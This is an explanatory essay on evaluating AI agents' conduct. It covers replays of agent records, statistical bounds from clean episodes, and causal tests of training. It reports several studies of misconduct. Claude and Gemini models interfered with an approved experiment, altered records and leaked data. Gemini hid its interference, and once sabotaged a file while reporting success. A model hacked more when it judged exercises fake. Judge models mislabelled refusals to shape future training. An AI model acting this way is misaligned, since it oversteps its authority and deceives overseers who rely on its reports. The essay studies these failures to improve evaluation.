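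Agents are harder to replay because their actions affect files and accounts that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the result of each action in about 120,000 programming tasks by OpenAI staff. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair containing one real and one invented, it chose the invented one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance, when the inventing model could consult the original episode, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past results and read-only versions of online services.

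People outside OpenAI can apply the method to WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from that older data were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

A supplier could replay its own records by giving the agent last March's inbox up to the moment when two customers wanted the same part. This would test the agent on real dilemmas at the rate they occurred. But the replay ends after the agent's next step, so it can show that the agent sold the part, not what then happened to the clinic. It also can't test whether the agent would misuse a power that earlier agents lacked, such as the ability to change contracts.

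Results on ordinary work can also differ sharply from results on tasks that tempt a model to break the rules. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the hacking exercises of Järviniemi and colleagues, Astra attempted the full attack more than four times as often as Sol. Astra's belief that those exercises were fake may explain part of the difference. One model may also behave better than another in everyday work but worse when a hard task tempts it to break the rules, and an average over everyday work would hide that.

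### Do repaired models fail in new scenarios?

Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenario that its earlier models failed. Lynch and colleagues looked for failures in other scenarios by writing new simulated workplaces and revising them until a model misbehaved. In one, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. In another, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to tidy records that reveal a suspicious payment to himself. In a third, an agent finds that its employer is publishing a misleading safety claim. The table shows the number of runs, out of 20, in which Claude models interfered with the experiment without permission, altered the founder's records, or sent confidential information outside the company.

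| Model | Interfered with experiment | Altered records | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

These models fail in new scenarios, though often in milder ways than blackmail. The Claude models told the team whenever they interfered with the experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. In one of those 11, it replaced a file so that the experiment would run without having any effect, and reported success.

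A further experiment raises a problem for using AI judges to produce training rewards. The researchers asked Claude models to label whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds in every case, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when told that "non-compliant" labels would train future models not to refuse, and 3.3% of the time when told that "compliant" labels would do so. A program that reads deliveries from a log gives the same result however the developer will use it.

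The researchers were searching for failures, so these counts can't serve as estimates of how often the models misbehave in real use. They also revised the scenarios against particular models, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. The results do show that a near-zero rate in one familiar scenario can't be treated as the rate for scenarios of that general kind. They don't show that the repair of the blackmail scenario was superficial, because a model can become better in general and still fail in a situation constructed to elicit misbehavior.

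### How much do 3,000 clean episodes prove?

Suppose the supplier's agent completes 3,000 simulated weeks without breaking a promise. If it breaks one with probability p in each week, and the weeks are independent, the probability of seeing no violation is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

$$(1 - p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.001$$

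The clean record is therefore compatible with a violation rate as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 cases in a million tasks. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate compatible with a clean record is 3 divided by the number of episodes, so lowering it to one case in a million would take about 3 million clean episodes. By the same reasoning, the 240 lights that all settled correctly are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.2%, and a model with no failures in 20 runs could still fail 14% of the time.

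Even the 0.1% limit assumes that the 3,000 weeks are independent and that every violation is detected. If the weeks consist of 100 stories that the agent went through 30 times each, and it nearly always acts the same way within a story, the record provides little more evidence than 100 independent weeks would, and the limit rises to about 3%. If the program or judge misses some violations, the limit is higher still.

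Deployment also has to resemble the simulation. Suppose 5% of real tasks are unlike anything the agent met there. The clean record sets no limit on violations in those tasks, so the upper limit for all tasks together is

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.051$$

or about 51,000 cases in a million. This is a worst case, and the true rate would probably be much lower. But the figure comes almost entirely from the unfamiliar 5%, and running more of the same simulated weeks wouldn't reduce it. The same goes for an agent that behaves well because it recognises the simulation. It could complete 3 million clean weeks, and the formula would describe only how it acts when it thinks it is in one.

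Sampling dangerous situations more often and correcting for the oversampling, as described earlier for rare harms, would make better use of the episodes. Williams and colleagues suggest this for their replays but add that it wouldn't reveal dangers that arise only from new abilities or tools.

### Predicting conduct is not explaining it

A forecast can be accurate without showing why a model behaves as it does. If replayed records predict that the supplier's agent will break one promise in 2,000, and it does, the firm has learned something useful but still doesn't know whether outcome rewards made the agent reliable. The agent may have kept its promises just as well before that training, or its reliability may come from the documents and conversations the developer trained it on earlier.

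To show that training caused a change in conduct, researchers have to compare models that differ only in that training. Kutasov and colleagues did this for one method, comparing a model trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well with one that lacked this training. The rate of blackmail in their test was 19% with the training and 65% without it. This is good evidence that the training changed the model's conduct in the test, but it isn't evidence about outcome rewards or about conduct in deployment.

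The experiments with matrix games and shopping advice also compared different rewards, and some of the effects carried over to other games or to standard tests. These experiments did not study deployment either. Williams and colleagues did, but they compared successive OpenAI models, which differ in many ways.

A supplier could help close this gap without putting its customers at risk. It would need two copies of one model, trained for the same length of time in the same simulated weeks, one rewarded only for profit and the other also penalized for harm and broken promises. Both would read the supplier's real inbox for several months and propose actions, while an employee decided what to do. If the second copy proposed fewer broken promises, the difference in reward would be the likely reason. But because neither copy would see its proposals carried out, the supplier would still not know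 how either would behave once its actions had real effects.
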